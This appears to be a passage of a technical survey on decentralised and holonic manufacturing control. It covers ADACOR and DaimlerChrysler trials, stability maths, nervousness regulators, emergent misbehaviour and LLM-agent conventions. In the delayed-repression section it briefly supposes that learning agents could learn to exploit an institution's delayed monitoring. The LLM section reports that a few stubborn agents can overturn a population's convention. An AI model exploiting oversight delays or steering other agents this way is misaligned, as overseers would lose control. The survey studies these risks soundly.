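ADACOR's own designers built every hierarchical baseline in the ADACOR studies. The Porto baseline was ADACOR with its self-organisation switched off. Comparing ADACOR with this baseline is a good way to measure what self-organisation adds, because everything else stays the same, but it can't show how ADACOR would perform against the scheduling software a factory would otherwise buy.

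The shared benchmark doesn't make the testing independent either. Leitão and Barbosa, who designed ADACOR2, helped write the benchmark, and Trentesaux co-wrote both ADACOR2 studies. This isn't improper, and sharing the orders, machine times and disturbances makes it easier for others to check the results. But a team that knows its own design well will usually get better results from it than from a rival design.

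The tests also cover a narrow range of disturbances. The benchmark includes a rush order, cancelled products and a complete restart, but the example tests of potential fields used none of these. Cavalieri (2000), in *An experimental benchmarking of two multiagent systems for production scheduling and control*, tested urgent orders as well as machine failures in simulations that compared two multi-agent designs. There is therefore much better evidence on breakdowns than on rush orders.

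The most serious gap in the evidence concerns failure of the central controller, which the machines are supposed to survive. The benchmark has one scenario in which a decision-making unit fails and another in which the communication network fails, but neither Trentesaux and colleagues' examples nor the ADACOR comparisons include either kind of failure. In both sets of tests, machines failed while the supervisors kept running.

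Averages can also hide how predictable a factory is, which may be what its manager most wants to know. A plant that always finishes in 500 seconds may be more useful than one that averages 480 but sometimes takes 700, because lorries and customers are waiting. Barbosa and colleagues recorded predictability in their 30 runs but, for simplicity, based their assessment on total time.

### Production 2000+

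The best-known industrial trial was at DaimlerChrysler. *Self-Organizing Manufacturing Control* (Bussmann and Schild, 2000) describes the control system of Production 2000+, a line for machining engine parts. Each workpiece, machine and conveyor switch has its own agent, and there is no central control unit. Whenever a workpiece leaves a machine, it auctions its remaining operations to machines further along the line, much as in a contract net. Only machines with room can bid. The workpiece goes to the bidder already responsible for the fewest workpieces or, if there is a tie, to the one that can do the most operations in a row.

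Each machine counts both the workpieces waiting for it and those it has finished that don't yet have a next machine. A machine with a limit of four therefore stops bidding when it has two of each. If this goes on, the machines before it can't pass on their work and stop bidding too, and eventually the loading station stops feeding in new workpieces. The line slows to the pace of its bottleneck before the conveyors jam. Preventing a jam matters because it can last long after the original fault is gone.

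Keeping workpieces out of full machines could bring the whole line to a standstill. If two machines are full and each holds a workpiece that only the other can process, both wait forever. The designers therefore let a workpiece enter a full machine when it has to go back up the line and has no other option. Bussmann and Schild prove that this exception prevents deadlock. They also prove that it keeps the total number of workpieces within the machines' combined limits, provided that every loop in the line has a single entrance. The auction alone doesn't guarantee that every workpiece will eventually get a machine, so the designers needed a separate queueing rule for that.

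Simulations of the system used product types, machining times and breakdown patterns from DaimlerChrysler's own factories. In a typical run of 63 hours with 36 machines, the line produced 70.54 workpieces an hour, or 99.7% of the theoretical optimum of 70.73. It lost about 12 workpieces out of nearly 4,500. In another simulation, with many different products and an irregular layout, the researchers found the results satisfactory but could not calculate the optimum for comparison.

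DaimlerChrysler then built a smaller version in Stuttgart as a bypass to an existing line for cylinder heads. Tests there confirmed the simulation results under factory conditions. The company later moved the line and added two machines, and it made cylinder heads for five years, until that model went out of production. This is far stronger evidence that agents can reliably control a real production line than results from a laboratory cell.

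DaimlerChrysler's new line is better evidence that holonic control works than that it outperforms central control. The company's existing lines reached at most 75% of their theoretical throughput, and the new line improved on that, but it also had better hardware. At least two machines could do each operation, and parallel conveyors let workpieces bypass a broken machine or travel back. Bussmann and Schild didn't run a central controller on the same equipment, so there is no way to tell how much of the improvement came from the agents. The line also provides little evidence about nesting, because the machines' agents bid as equals and don't form larger holons.

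Despite the technical success, DaimlerChrysler never built a second line of this kind. The line's main advantage was flexibility, which costs money at once and pays off only if the products change. Suppose a flexible line costs €3 million more than a simple one and saves €1 million each time the product changes. It breaks even at the third change, but a line may make the same part for five years. DaimlerChrysler rarely made more than two or three major variants on one line. Simpler systems, in which an overhead gantry loads the machines, gave similar productivity gains for less money, and the company chose them for nearly all its later lines.

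### Other industrial uses

Other firms have used agents for narrower jobs. ADACOR's designers applied its principles to quality control at a Whirlpool washing-machine factory and at Volkswagen AutoEuropa, a car plant in Portugal. *Alignment of ADACOR Holonic Architecture with RAMI4.0 and Industry 5.0 Principles* (Leitao and Barbosa, 2025) reports that the Volkswagen system reduced the number of cars with defects and the number that needed alignment by 10% each, cut the cost of unnecessary alignment by 15%, and halved inspection time.

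These savings are useful, but the agents combined inspection and production data to catch defects early. Better use of data could explain the gains, whether agents or a central computer did the analysis. The figures don't show that agents schedule machines better than a central planner does.

MasDISPO, a system of agents, supports production decisions in the steelworks of the German steelmaker Saarstahl (Jacobi, León-Soto and colleagues, 2007). Decision support is easier to introduce into a factory than automatic control, because people can compare the advice with their own plans before acting on it.

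### Why few factories use holonic control

Valette (2022), in *Toward an anthropocentric approach for intelligent manufacturing systems' control architectures*, calls designs that combine central and decentralised control "hardly present in the industrial landscape" after 20 years of research in their favour. This is a specialist's judgement rather than a count of factories, but it fits the history of Production 2000+. Valette suspects this is because the designs are not general enough and people may find them hard to accept.

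A design that isn't general must be worked out again for each plant. The Porto system, for example, needed a description of its products, machines and organisation, and software to connect each type of machine. Common standards should reduce this work. One candidate is RAMI4.0, a German reference model for describing factory equipment and the software around it. Leitao and Barbosa find that ADACOR generally fits the model well, though ADACOR covers only production and would need extending to jobs such as maintenance and logistics. RAMI4.0 also gives each piece of equipment a standard digital description. Researchers are developing versions of these descriptions that can cooperate with one another, but Leitao and Barbosa write that industry has not widely adopted them yet.

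Acceptance depends partly on what people on the factory floor can see and change. If a machine stops following the schedule, the operator needs to know whether it has switched to a better plan or has a fault, and how to overrule it. ADACOR can represent operators as holons, but it doesn't specify how agents and people should communicate. Leitao and Barbosa point out that the IEEE standard for connecting agents to machines doesn't cover this either.

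Managers also have little evidence that new control designs will work. Trentesaux and colleagues write that very few reach industry or even a test in real conditions, partly because researchers struggle to evaluate performance reliably enough to persuade a firm to take the risk. A formal proof can provide some assurance, as it did for deadlocks at DaimlerChrysler, but it doesn't guarantee delivery dates. A cautious firm could start with a bypass, as DaimlerChrysler did, so that the old line can keep working if the new one fails.

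## When do decentralised systems settle, and when do they oscillate?

In the factory trials, disruption usually began with a broken machine. A group of agents can also cause disruption while every machine is working. If all the agents react to the same outdated information, they may rush to fix a problem that is already solved, create the opposite problem, and then overcorrect in the other direction.

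A system is stable if it returns to its previous state after a small disturbance. Under some definitions, it only has to stay close to that state. A stable system can still perform badly, as a jammed production line does. An unstable system may drift away from its previous state, oscillate, or become chaotic. A chaotic system follows fixed rules but moves irregularly, and two almost identical starting states soon lead to very different results.

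### How delay causes swings

Suppose two machines do the same work, and a group of agents moves jobs from the longer queue to the shorter one. Let d(t) be the number of jobs by which the first queue exceeds the second in round t. If the agents have current information and correct a proportion k of the difference each round, then

d(t+1) = d(t) − k·d(t)

Each round multiplies the difference between the queues by 1 − k, so the difference shrinks towards zero for any k between 0 and 2. At k = 1, the queues are equal after one round.

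Now suppose that the agents' information is one round old:

d(t+1) = d(t) − k·d(t−1)

This settles only if k is between 0 and 1. The table starts with two rounds at 20.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 | −5 | −5 | −2.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| k = 1.2 | 20 | 20 | −4 | −28 | −23.2 | 10.4 | 38.2 | 25.8 | −20.1 | −51.0 |

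With k = 0.5, the agents overshoot a little, but after eight rounds the difference is a sixteenth of what it was. With k = 1.2, the queues are nearly level in round 2, but the agents are still acting on the report of 20 from round 1, so they move another 12 jobs the wrong way, and each job moved changes the difference by two. With current information, the queues would settle even at k = 1.2, as the difference would go from 20 to −4, then 0.8, then −0.16.

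The limit of 1 comes from trying a solution of the form d(t) = z^t, which gives z² − z + k = 0. Up to k = 1/4, both roots are positive numbers below 1, and the difference fades without overshooting. Above 1/4, the roots are a complex pair of size √k, so the difference oscillates and the size of its swings is multiplied by √k each round. At k = 1 exactly, the difference repeats the cycle 20, 20, 0, −20, −20, 0.

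Older information lowers the limit on k further. If the information is m rounds old, k must stay below 2·sin(π/(4m + 2)), which is 0.62 for two rounds and 0.15 for ten. Real queues can't fall below zero, so the swings would stop growing once all the jobs were piling up first at one machine and then at the other.

Decentralisation makes k hard to control because k depends on the whole group. If ten agents each correct a tenth of the reported difference, k is 1. Adding two identical agents raises it to 1.2, which takes the group past the limit even though no agent has changed its behaviour. No agent can detect this from its own program, whereas a central dispatcher could count the jobs it was moving. The limit on the step size in average consensus guards against the same kind of overcorrection, though there the swings can occur without any delay.

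### Computational ecosystems

The computer scientists Tad Hogg and Bernardo Huberman studied this problem in "computational ecosystems", large groups of programs that compete for limited resources. Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, set out the model. Each agent uses one of two resources, and the payoff from each resource depends on how many agents are using it. Agents reconsider their choice at random moments, on average once per time unit, and they misjudge the payoffs by a random amount. If f is the share of agents using the first resource and their information is τ time units old, then

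df/dt = −(f(t) − ρ(f(t−τ)))

Here ρ is the probability that an agent prefers the first resource, given the old information. The share f always moves towards what the agents would choose if the old information were still true.

In Youssefmir and Huberman's main example, the two resources pay equally when 75% of the agents use the first one, and this split also gives the highest average payoff. Because the agents make errors, the share using the first resource would instead settle at about 70%. According to the paper's stability equation, it settles there only if the agents' information is less than about 0.57 time units old. The shortest delay in the example is 5 time units, and when nearly all the agents act on information that old, the share fluctuates chaotically.

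Making the agents worse informed can help. If their errors are four times as large, they react so weakly to differences in payoff that the group settles whatever the delay. It settles at 62%, further from the best split, but the average payoff in this example falls by less than 2%. *Beliefs and Cooperation* reports the same effect in groups of opportunistic agents that decide whether to cooperate. Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2005), in *Handling emergent resource use oscillations*, propose misinforming agents selectively to stop such swings. That might be acceptable inside one company's computer network, but a haulage firm that discovered the port was sending its trucks false queue lengths would probably stop trusting any of the port's data.

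*Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (Hogg and Huberman, 1991) proposed a remedy that doesn't require misleading anyone. Agents can choose among strategies, and more agents adopt the strategies that earn more. Youssefmir and Huberman's version has 100 strategies, which use information between 5 and 45 time units old, and 99% of the agents start with the strategy that uses the freshest information. The group is chaotic at first but settles as agents spread out over the other strategies.

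Any one of those delays would be too long if every agent used it. The mixture works because the agents no longer react together. While some respond to an old peak, others respond to an old trough, and their moves partly cancel. This is a reason not to give every vehicle in a fleet the same software and data feed, even if both are the best available.

Youssefmir and Huberman found a flaw in this remedy when they simulated 5,000 individual agents instead of solving equations for the average. Long calm periods alternated with sudden bursts of oscillation. Once the group has settled, every strategy earns the same, so nothing holds the mix of strategies in place. The mix drifts at random until it leaves the range that keeps the group stable. Then a burst begins, some strategies again earn more than others, and the mix moves back. Calm periods in large populations are less secure than the usual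 statistics of large numbers would suggest, because the mix can drift there too.

How often agents change strategy also affects stability. With 2,000 agents and three strategies, Youssefmir and Huberman compared switching rates of 0.01 and 0.2 per time unit. The faster rate produced more bursts, but they ended sooner. At the slower rate, a manager might take a long quiet period as proof of stability, although the next burst would last longer.

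### When links come and go

The swings so far came from late information about one shared quantity. Subsystems that settle on their own can also destabilise each other when connected. In a decentralised system, the connections change too, as vehicles move out of radio range or firms join and leave.

Siljak (1972), in *Stability of Large-Scale Systems under Structural Perturbations*, introduced connective stability for this situation. A system has it if it remains stable however its subsystems connect and disconnect during operation. Take two quays, and let x1 and x2 measure how far each one's backlog is from normal. If the quays are separate, the backlogs return to normal at rates of at least a1 and a2. When they are connected, a deviation at the second quay can push the first by at most b12 times its size, and b21 limits the push in the other direction. The pair is certainly stable if

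a1·a2 > b12·b21

This is because a constant deviation of 1 at the second quay can sustain a deviation of at most b12/a1 at the first. That deviation can in turn sustain one of at most (b12/a1)·(b21/a2) at the second. If this product is below 1, a disturbance shrinks each time it goes round the loop.

With both decay rates at 2 and both couplings at 1, the test compares 4 with 1 and the pair passes. With couplings of 3, it compares 4 with 9 and the pair fails. The pair's behaviour then depends on the direction of each coupling. If a backlog at either quay adds to the backlog at the other, equal deviations at both grow at rate 1. If a backlog at the second quay adds to the first quay's work, but a backlog at the first reduces the second's, the deviations oscillate and shrink at rate 2, so the pair is stable despite failing the test.

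Siljak proves in *Large-Scale Systems* that, for limits of this kind, the test is exact for the whole class of systems that fit them. If the numbers fail the test, at least one system in the class is unstable, though it may not be the one the designer has built. If they pass, every system in the class is stable, including those whose links weaken, drop out or return at any time. Losing a link only reduces a coupling, so it can't turn a pass into a fail.

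Each subsystem must be able to settle on its own. A truck that holds its distance only by following messages from the truck in front would not meet this requirement, however well the two drove together, because it cannot steady itself if the messages stop.

Adding subsystems can also use up the margin. Suppose every subsystem has a decay rate of 2 and can affect every other with a strength of up to 0.15. With 14 subsystems, the combined effect of the others on any one is at most 13 × 0.15 = 1.95, which is below 2, so the system passes. A fifteenth subsystem raises that maximum to 2.1. A port could therefore lose its guarantee of settling by connecting one more quay identical to the others.

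Siljak presents this work as rigorous support for Simon's idea that stable parts make reliable complex systems. It accounts for how strongly the parts affect one another, which the watchmaker story leaves out. The method also suits a holarchy. An engineer first shows that each subsystem is stable, using one number for its distance from rest, much as energy measures the motion of a pendulum. The upper level then needs only those numbers and the limits on the couplings. For 20 vehicles with six variables each, this replaces a problem in 120 variables with a 20-by-20 table.

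But summarising each subsystem in one number makes the limits cautious, so some stable systems will fail the test. Siljak also leaves open how best to divide a system into parts. The model has no delays, so passing the test doesn't rule out the swings between the two machines.

Strong coupling limits local control in other models as well. In *Local Controls for Large Assemblies of Nonlinear Elements*, Youssefmir and Huberman designed controllers that use only local information and adjust only local settings. These controllers could bring a large system to the desired state quickly, but they failed beyond critical coupling strengths.

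### What local controllers can't change

Agents can try to stabilise a system that isn't stable by itself. Sometimes no program they could run will work, because the agent that could correct the instability can't observe it.

Suppose a storage yard gets slower as it fills, so any excess backlog x grows at rate 1. A gate agent can change arrivals by an amount u, which gives dx/dt = x + u. Only a second agent, in the yard, can see x, but it cannot control the gate. A central controller would set u = −2x, and the backlog would shrink at rate 1. With two separate agents, nothing the gate agent sees depends on x, so the backlog keeps growing whatever programs they run.

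A system's behaviour near its resting point is a combination of patterns called modes, each growing or decaying at its own rate. The growing backlog is a decentralised fixed mode, a concept from Wang and Davison (1973), *On the stabilization of decentralized control systems*. They considered linear systems with unchanging rules and several local controllers, each with its own measurements. A mode is fixed if local controllers that multiply their current measurements by constants can't change it, whatever the constants. Local controllers with memory can't change it either, and they can stabilise the system if and only if all its fixed modes already decay by themselves.

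Alavian and Rotkowitz (2014) report in *Stabilizing Decentralized Systems with Arbitrary Information Structure* that local controllers can move the remaining modes as close as the designer likes to any chosen rates. They note that Wang and Davison (1973) claimed their results after demonstrating only a preliminary step. The 1973 work also assumed that each control input depended on a single measurement, while Alavian and Rotkowitz allow any pattern of which inputs depend on which measurements.

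Changing the pattern can remove a fixed mode. The obvious way is to let the yard agent send the gate agent a message, but a physical connection may do as well. Say the yard agent can lengthen a truck queue z that the gate agent can see, and that the queue otherwise shrinks at rate 3. If the yard agent adds to the queue at a rate of 4x, and the gate agent cuts arrivals by z, the equations are

dx/dt = x − z

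dz/dt = 4x − 3z

Both modes now decay at rate 1. The gate agent still doesn't have the backlog figure, but it gets enough information from the queue. Park and Sahai argue that controllers in decentralised linear systems communicate through the equipment in this way, and that the limit on stabilising such a system is a limit on that communication.

This check is useful before writing or training agents because it distinguishes a bad program from a missing connection. The theorem covers linear controllers whose rules don't change with time. Controllers that vary over time can move some fixed modes, but not the backlog in the yard, because no information about it reached the gate until the agents had the queue data.

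### Nervous factories

Factory researchers use "nervousness" for a tendency to change plans or structure too often in response to small disturbances. *A Nervousness Regulator Framework for Dynamic Hybrid Control Architectures* (Jimenez, Bekrar and colleagues, 2016) traces it to materials planning systems, where the plans of low-level units kept changing even though the master schedule hardly did.

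Agents that book ahead are particularly prone to oscillation. In a delegate multi-agent system, for example, orders upset one another's forecasts if they switch routes too readily. Hadeli, Valckenaers and their co-workers in Leuven studied this problem. According to Jimenez and colleagues, the Leuven group's remedy is to have each agent check that the improvement it expects is good enough, and then decide partly at random whether to switch.

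Jimenez and colleagues tested the random part on a simulation of the Valenciennes assembly cell. Each of seven jobs chose its machine either by potential fields or by taking the first one available, which gave 128 combinations of rules. They ranked the combinations by how quickly each finished the work when left unchanged. A switching program checked the queues every 20 time units. If more than four jobs were due to use the same machine, the program moved two places up the list, towards more reactive combinations. When the queues were short, it moved back towards combinations with better results. The regulator drew a random number between 0 and 1 and blocked the switch if the number was above 0.9.

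| Control | Time to finish all jobs |
|---|---|
| One combination throughout | 607 |
| Switching, no regulator | 509.40 (mean of 30 runs) |
| Switching, with regulator | 473.76 (mean of 30 runs) |

The regulator saved 7%, which is a lot given that it blocks only one switch in ten. A run of about 500 time units has only 25 chances to switch, so the regulator would typically block two or three at most. The difference is borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05), and I would want to see it repeated before relying on it.

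The baseline is also weak. It ranked 80th among the combinations, so a better fixed choice might have closed much of the gap. Jimenez and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't show that constant switching causes nervousness, and they didn't confirm that the jobs changed their intentions less often.

ADACOR2, which lets holons regroup as well as change their behaviour, has a more elaborate safeguard. Barbosa and colleagues give each holon a stabiliser that checks every proposed change. The stabiliser can block a change if it detects chaotic behaviour, if the holon is changing too often, or if other holons are changing at the same time. In the last case, the holons may have to agree on the change first.

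The stabiliser borrows from the PID controller, a standard industrial device that combines the present error (proportional), the accumulated error (integral) and the rate at which the error is changing (derivative). Barbosa and colleagues use it to limit how fast a holon responds and how far it may depart from the best known plan. They don't publish settings in their account of ADACOR2's structure, but a simple version could set a waiting time like this:

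waiting time = 5 × present excess + 2 × total excess + 1 × change in excess

Here "excess" means the number of changes per minute above a holon's allowance, and the result is in seconds. If a holon exceeds its allowance by one change in the first minute and three in the second, it must wait 15 + 8 + 2 = 25 seconds before its next change. If it stays within its allowance in the third minute, the wait falls to 0 + 8 − 3 = 5 seconds. A fixed limit would treat a holon that is briefly busy the same as one that persistently makes too many changes.

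This kind of stabiliser is a feedback loop that works from past measurements, so a badly tuned one could make a holon alternate between freezing and overreacting. In their test of movable machines, Barbosa and colleagues didn't compare holons with and without the stabiliser, so it is unclear how much it contributes.

### What it costs to calm a system

The two-machine example with k = 1.2 and information one round old shows how differently the common remedies work.

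| Remedy | Effect on the two machines | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold: ignore reported differences below 10 | The swings still grow, with peaks of 28, 39 and 55 | Small imbalances remain |
| Waiting time: act only in every second round | 20, −4, −4, 0.8, 0.8, −0.16 | A new imbalance may wait an extra round |
| Random switching: each agent acts with a probability of one half | k averages 0.6, and the swings fade | Some agents that ought to act at once don't |
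| Smaller corrections: k = 0.1 | No overshoot | About 25 rounds to get the difference below 1.25, against eight with k = 0.5 |

Thresholds are good at suppressing pointless changes. If queue reports are randomly off by two or three jobs, agents without a threshold will move jobs back and forth indefinitely. But a threshold does little about overcorrection, because large swings exceed it.

Waiting works here because the old report is accurate again by the time the agents act. The pause must be at least as long as the delay, which is a problem if the delay is unknown or grows when the network is busy.

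Random switching needs no such timing or communication between agents, but in this example the swings shrink only if each agent acts less than 83% of the time. Blocking one change in ten, as Jimenez and colleagues did, would leave k at 1.08, and the swings would still grow.

In a holarchy, the upper levels can also decide less often than the lower ones. With k = 0.5, a difference between two machines falls to a sixteenth in eight rounds, so a head that reconsiders every eight rounds sees figures that have nearly settled, like the temperatures within one of Simon's rooms. If each level is eight times slower than the one below, the third level decides every 64 rounds. If each round takes a minute, a problem that only the top level can solve may wait more than an hour. Designers can let urgent reports through at once, as ADACOR does when a machine fails, but every exception makes the upper level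 react at the fast pace that the slower timetable was meant to prevent.

### Agents that learn or change their links

These limits all depend on assumptions about how strongly agents react, which may stop holding if the agents learn. For example, learning could raise k from a safe 0.8 to above 1.

*Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Itkin, 2026) examines agents that gain from an activity which an institution punishes. The institution reacts to an alarm signal that is Δ time units old. Near the resting point, the system is stable if b·Δ is below π/2, where b is the overall strength of the correction. The two machines follow nearly the same rule when the delay is long. When their information is ten rounds old, the limit on k is 0.15, and multiplying it by 10.5 rounds gives 1.57, which is π/2 to two decimal places.

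In Itkin's formula, the critical delay falls as the punishment switches on more sharply around its threshold, so a more decisive institution can tolerate less delay before the system oscillates. Just past the critical delay, the oscillations are small. They grow as the delay increases but stay bounded.

Itkin then simulated 240 agents in a network of six communities, with 50 runs for each setting, and compared three kinds of agent. Fixed agents chose actions at random with unchanging probabilities. Reactive agents responded to the latest alarm and had no memory. Learning agents used Q-learning. Each kept a table of the reward it expected from each action in each of 36 situations, and updated the table from experience. A run counted as "runaway" if more than 40% of agents were in the most punishable category at any time in its second half.

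With no delay, the reactive agents were stable in every run, but once the delay reached eight steps, 96% of their runs were runaway. The fixed agents ignored the alarm, so their runs were never runaway. The learning agents fell in between, with 66% of runs runaway at a delay of 20 steps. They had learned to associate the activity with past punishment, so they were slower to take it up when the alarm was quiet. But they were restless even with no delay, and only about 42% of those runs were stable.

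Learning therefore helped against delay in this model, but it also caused some instability that the simpler agents didn't have. This was one simulation of very simple learners on a fixed network, and the result may not hold for more capable agents, which might learn to anticipate the institution's delay and exploit it.

Siljak's test is the guarantee that carries over best to autonomous agents. It allows for nonlinear behaviour that changes over time, so it applies to both programmed and learned behaviour, as long as the decay rates and coupling limits still hold. It also allows links to change, but only links that the designer included in the calculation. A vehicle that starts exchanging jobs with a new partner adds a coupling that the calculation left out.

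The limit on k in the two-machine example assumes that k is constant. If the agents keep changing k, keeping its average below 1 does not in general guarantee that the system will settle. Adding a link can remove an obstacle caused by fixed modes, and losing a link can create one, so the designer has to repeat the fixed-mode analysis for each pattern of links. The tests of nervousness regulators don't guarantee settling even for agents that don't learn.

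For learning agents, then, something outside the learned program has to enforce the limits. A port could cap the number of jobs each vehicle may hand over per round and have separate software refuse any transfer above the cap. The cap would have to fall as vehicles joined, because the total number of jobs handed over matters. Either the vehicles need a reliable count of the fleet, or the port has to set the cap for the largest fleet it will ever allow.

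## Can designers predict how the whole system will behave?

A cap on transfers protects the port against a kind of trouble its engineers already understand. They also need to know about trouble they haven't thought of. Engineers usually discuss this under the name "emergence", which runs together three different claims. Someone who calls a behaviour emergent may mean that it belongs to the whole and to none of the parts, that nobody could have found it without running or simulating the system, or just that it surprised the designers. One can be true without the others:

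| Behaviour | Belongs only to the whole? | Takes a simulation to find? | Surprises the designers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that average their workloads settle on the mean | Yes | No, algebra gives it | No |
| Queues swing more and more widely because agents act on old information | Yes | No, a formula gives the limit | Yes, if nobody did the sum |
| Trucks queue in a particular pattern on a busy day | Yes | Probably | No, the designers expected queues somewhere |
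| A crane's sensor fails in heavy rain | No | No | Yes |

Published definitions differ in the same way. For Soyez and colleagues, emergent behaviour means that the constituent systems can reach the overall goal only by acting together, which makes it a design requirement. Dabrowski and Mills (2006), in *A Program of Work for Understanding Emergent Behavior in Global Grid Systems*, define it as coherent system-wide properties that nobody can deduce directly from the individual components. The word "directly" means that emergent behaviour can still be predictable. No agent's program contains the size of the group or the age of its information, but an engineer who knows both can work out whether the queues will swing.

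Fromm's *Types and Forms of Emergence* arranges types of emergence on a scale, from intended and predictable behaviour in machines to weak, multiple and strong emergence. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) applies this scale to AI agents. It emphasises feedback in which the agents shape the behaviour of the whole system, which then changes the agents.

### Emergent misbehaviour

In *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (2006), the computer scientist Jeffrey Mogul warned that unwanted emergent behaviour would increase as software became more complex, interconnected and geographically spread out. He was writing about systems that don't work as intended even though each of their parts does. Gomez (2009), in *11/3 Reviews*, and other students in a Brown University seminar discussed his examples, which include the Ethernet capture effect.

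On an early Ethernet, computers shared one cable. If two transmitted at once, both stopped and waited a random number of time slots. A computer chose 0 or 1 after its first collision, 0 to 3 after a second collision on the same message, and 0 to 7 after a third. Suppose computers A and B collide and A draws the shorter wait. A sends its message and starts on another while B is still trying to send its first. If they collide again, A chooses from 0 and 1 because its message is new, while B chooses from 0 to 3. Of the eight equally likely combinations, A goes first in five, B goes first in one, and they collide again in two. If A goes first this time too, its chance of going first after the next collision is 13 in 16, and B's is 1 in 16. Both computers follow the standard, and waiting longer is a sensible response to congestion, but B's chances get worse each time it loses.

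Rushby (2013) points out in *Emergent Misbehavior* that most of Mogul's examples involve poor performance or unfairness rather than outright failure. Mogul proposed sorting the examples into categories, two of which are especially relevant to groups of agents.

One problem is unwanted synchronisation. Internet routers regularly send their neighbours updates about routes. If a router receives an update while preparing its own, it may deal with both before restarting its timer. The two routers then restart their timers together, and others can join them. If each of 20 routers needs a tenth of a second to process an update, the updates cause no trouble when spread over half a minute, but they keep every router busy for two seconds when they all arrive at once. Adding enough random variation to the timers breaks up the cluster. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) treats router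 synchronisation as an overlooked example of metastability, in which feedback between correctly working components keeps a system in a degraded state.

The other is livelock, in which agents stay active and keep reacting to each other but make no progress. Two vehicles that meet in a narrow aisle might both reverse to make room, then both drive forward again, and repeat this indefinitely. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) distinguishes livelock from deadlock, in which every agent is blocked.

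Gomez objects that "emergent misbehaviour" may be a grand name for bugs. Ants and drivers act without seeing the whole system, but the author of a piece of software usually does see it, so failing to predict the software's behaviour is much like writing a faulty program. James Tavares, another student in the seminar, adds that the definition of emergent misbehaviour could keep changing as engineers learn to avoid known problems.

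This is a good objection when one team designs everything. It is weaker for a system of systems, because nobody designed the whole and each owner can truthfully say that its part meets its specification. Rushby suspects that such failures are merely unexpected, but thinks it may be useful to treat them as a different kind of failure in sufficiently complicated systems.

### Structures and conventions that nobody assigned

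Agents can also produce useful order without a designer assigning it. Paggi and colleagues describe a network where any agent may query any other, but each is limited to ten messages. An outside user repeatedly asks whether a car is comfortable enough for its type and price, at first querying three agents, A, B and C. A has the lowest error rate, 5% against 10% for B and 25% for C, so from step 14 the user asks only A. A consults the others about details such as air conditioning, and so becomes the head of a holon without anyone appointing it. A then runs out of messages, and by step 36 the holon no longer exists. The user settles on B at step 46, but B has run out too, and by step 49 the user is asking C.

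Paggi and colleagues designed the rules to encourage holons, so the result was expected. They couldn't predict which agents would form them, because response times and some decisions were random. They also calculated that other structures become vanishingly rare as the network grows. That calculation treats agents as choosing favourite partners independently and at random, but agents favour whoever answers best. Two agents may well share a favourite, so messages can bypass the head.

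Language-model agents can also settle on conventions. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, which *Science Advances* published in 2025, had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each group, all the agents ran on the same model. The rules were simple:

1. The program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten.
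2. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
3. Each agent sees the results of its last five games. Its instructions don't mention a wider group or reward agreement across it.

With three of the four models, the whole group was using one letter by round 15, and the fourth model took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from 26 letters.

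Some letters won far more often than others, even with models that showed no preference in their first game. The researchers traced this bias in a version with two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents initially chose each about equally often. After two failed games, one with each letter, agents that had started with M went back to M 85% of the time, but those that had started with Q went back to Q only 45% of the time. By the third game, agents chose M about 56% of the time overall, and each success with M then made the next more likely.

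Testing only an agent's first choice would miss this bias, but testing its responses to different memories can reveal it. With two words and five remembered games, there are 1,365 possible memories. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured how four models responded to each possible memory. For very large groups, they then used this equation:

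dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i·x_j·P_k(i, j)

Here x_k is the share of agents with memory k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term counts agents losing memory k, and the double sum counts agents gaining it.

Above a certain group size, the same word won every time, as the equation predicts. This threshold ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". For two other pairs, large Llama groups never settled on a winner. So in most cases the bias was a surprising property of the group, but finding it did not require simulating the whole group.

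The equation assumes that any agent can meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed simulated agents based on the same four models in networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. When agents based on GPT-4o's responses chose between "tall" and "short", "tall" won at least 99.5% of runs if every agent could meet every other, but "short" won at least 94.5% if each agent had only four neighbours. Such reversals occurred in only two of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, but they show that a designer can know exactly how every agent behaves and still predict the wrong outcome by ignoring which agents are linked.

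A few stubborn agents can overturn an established convention. Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the alternative word. Across the models tested, the share needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2%, or one agent in 48, to 67%. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned their weaker convention without any stubborn agents. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the threshold varies too much between them to give a reliable figure for newer ones.

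The stubborn agents' position in the network also matters. On Passaro and colleagues' most uneven network, the median share of stubborn agents needed to change the convention was 3% when they had the most links, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they had the fewest. The heads of large holons also have many links, so stubborn agents in those positions may be similarly effective at changing a convention, though the study did not test a holarchy.

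Agents can agree quickly without negotiating a convention if they already share a default. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), agents based on five models matched in all their first 20 games, always by choosing the first name on the list. Flint Ashery and colleagues avoided this problem by shuffling the list for each agent. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) recalls a case outside such games, in which a swarm of agents organised itself inside an evaluation environment.

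### Why designers can't check everything

Suppose a vehicle can be idle, moving, loading, charging or broken. Ten such vehicles have 5^10 joint states, or about 9.8 million. Twenty have about 95 trillion. A computer that checks a million states a second would need ten seconds for ten vehicles, three years for 20 and about 30 million years for 30. *The Singularity Theory of Concurrent Programs* (2025) concludes that exhaustive checking is infeasible for all but the most trivial systems.

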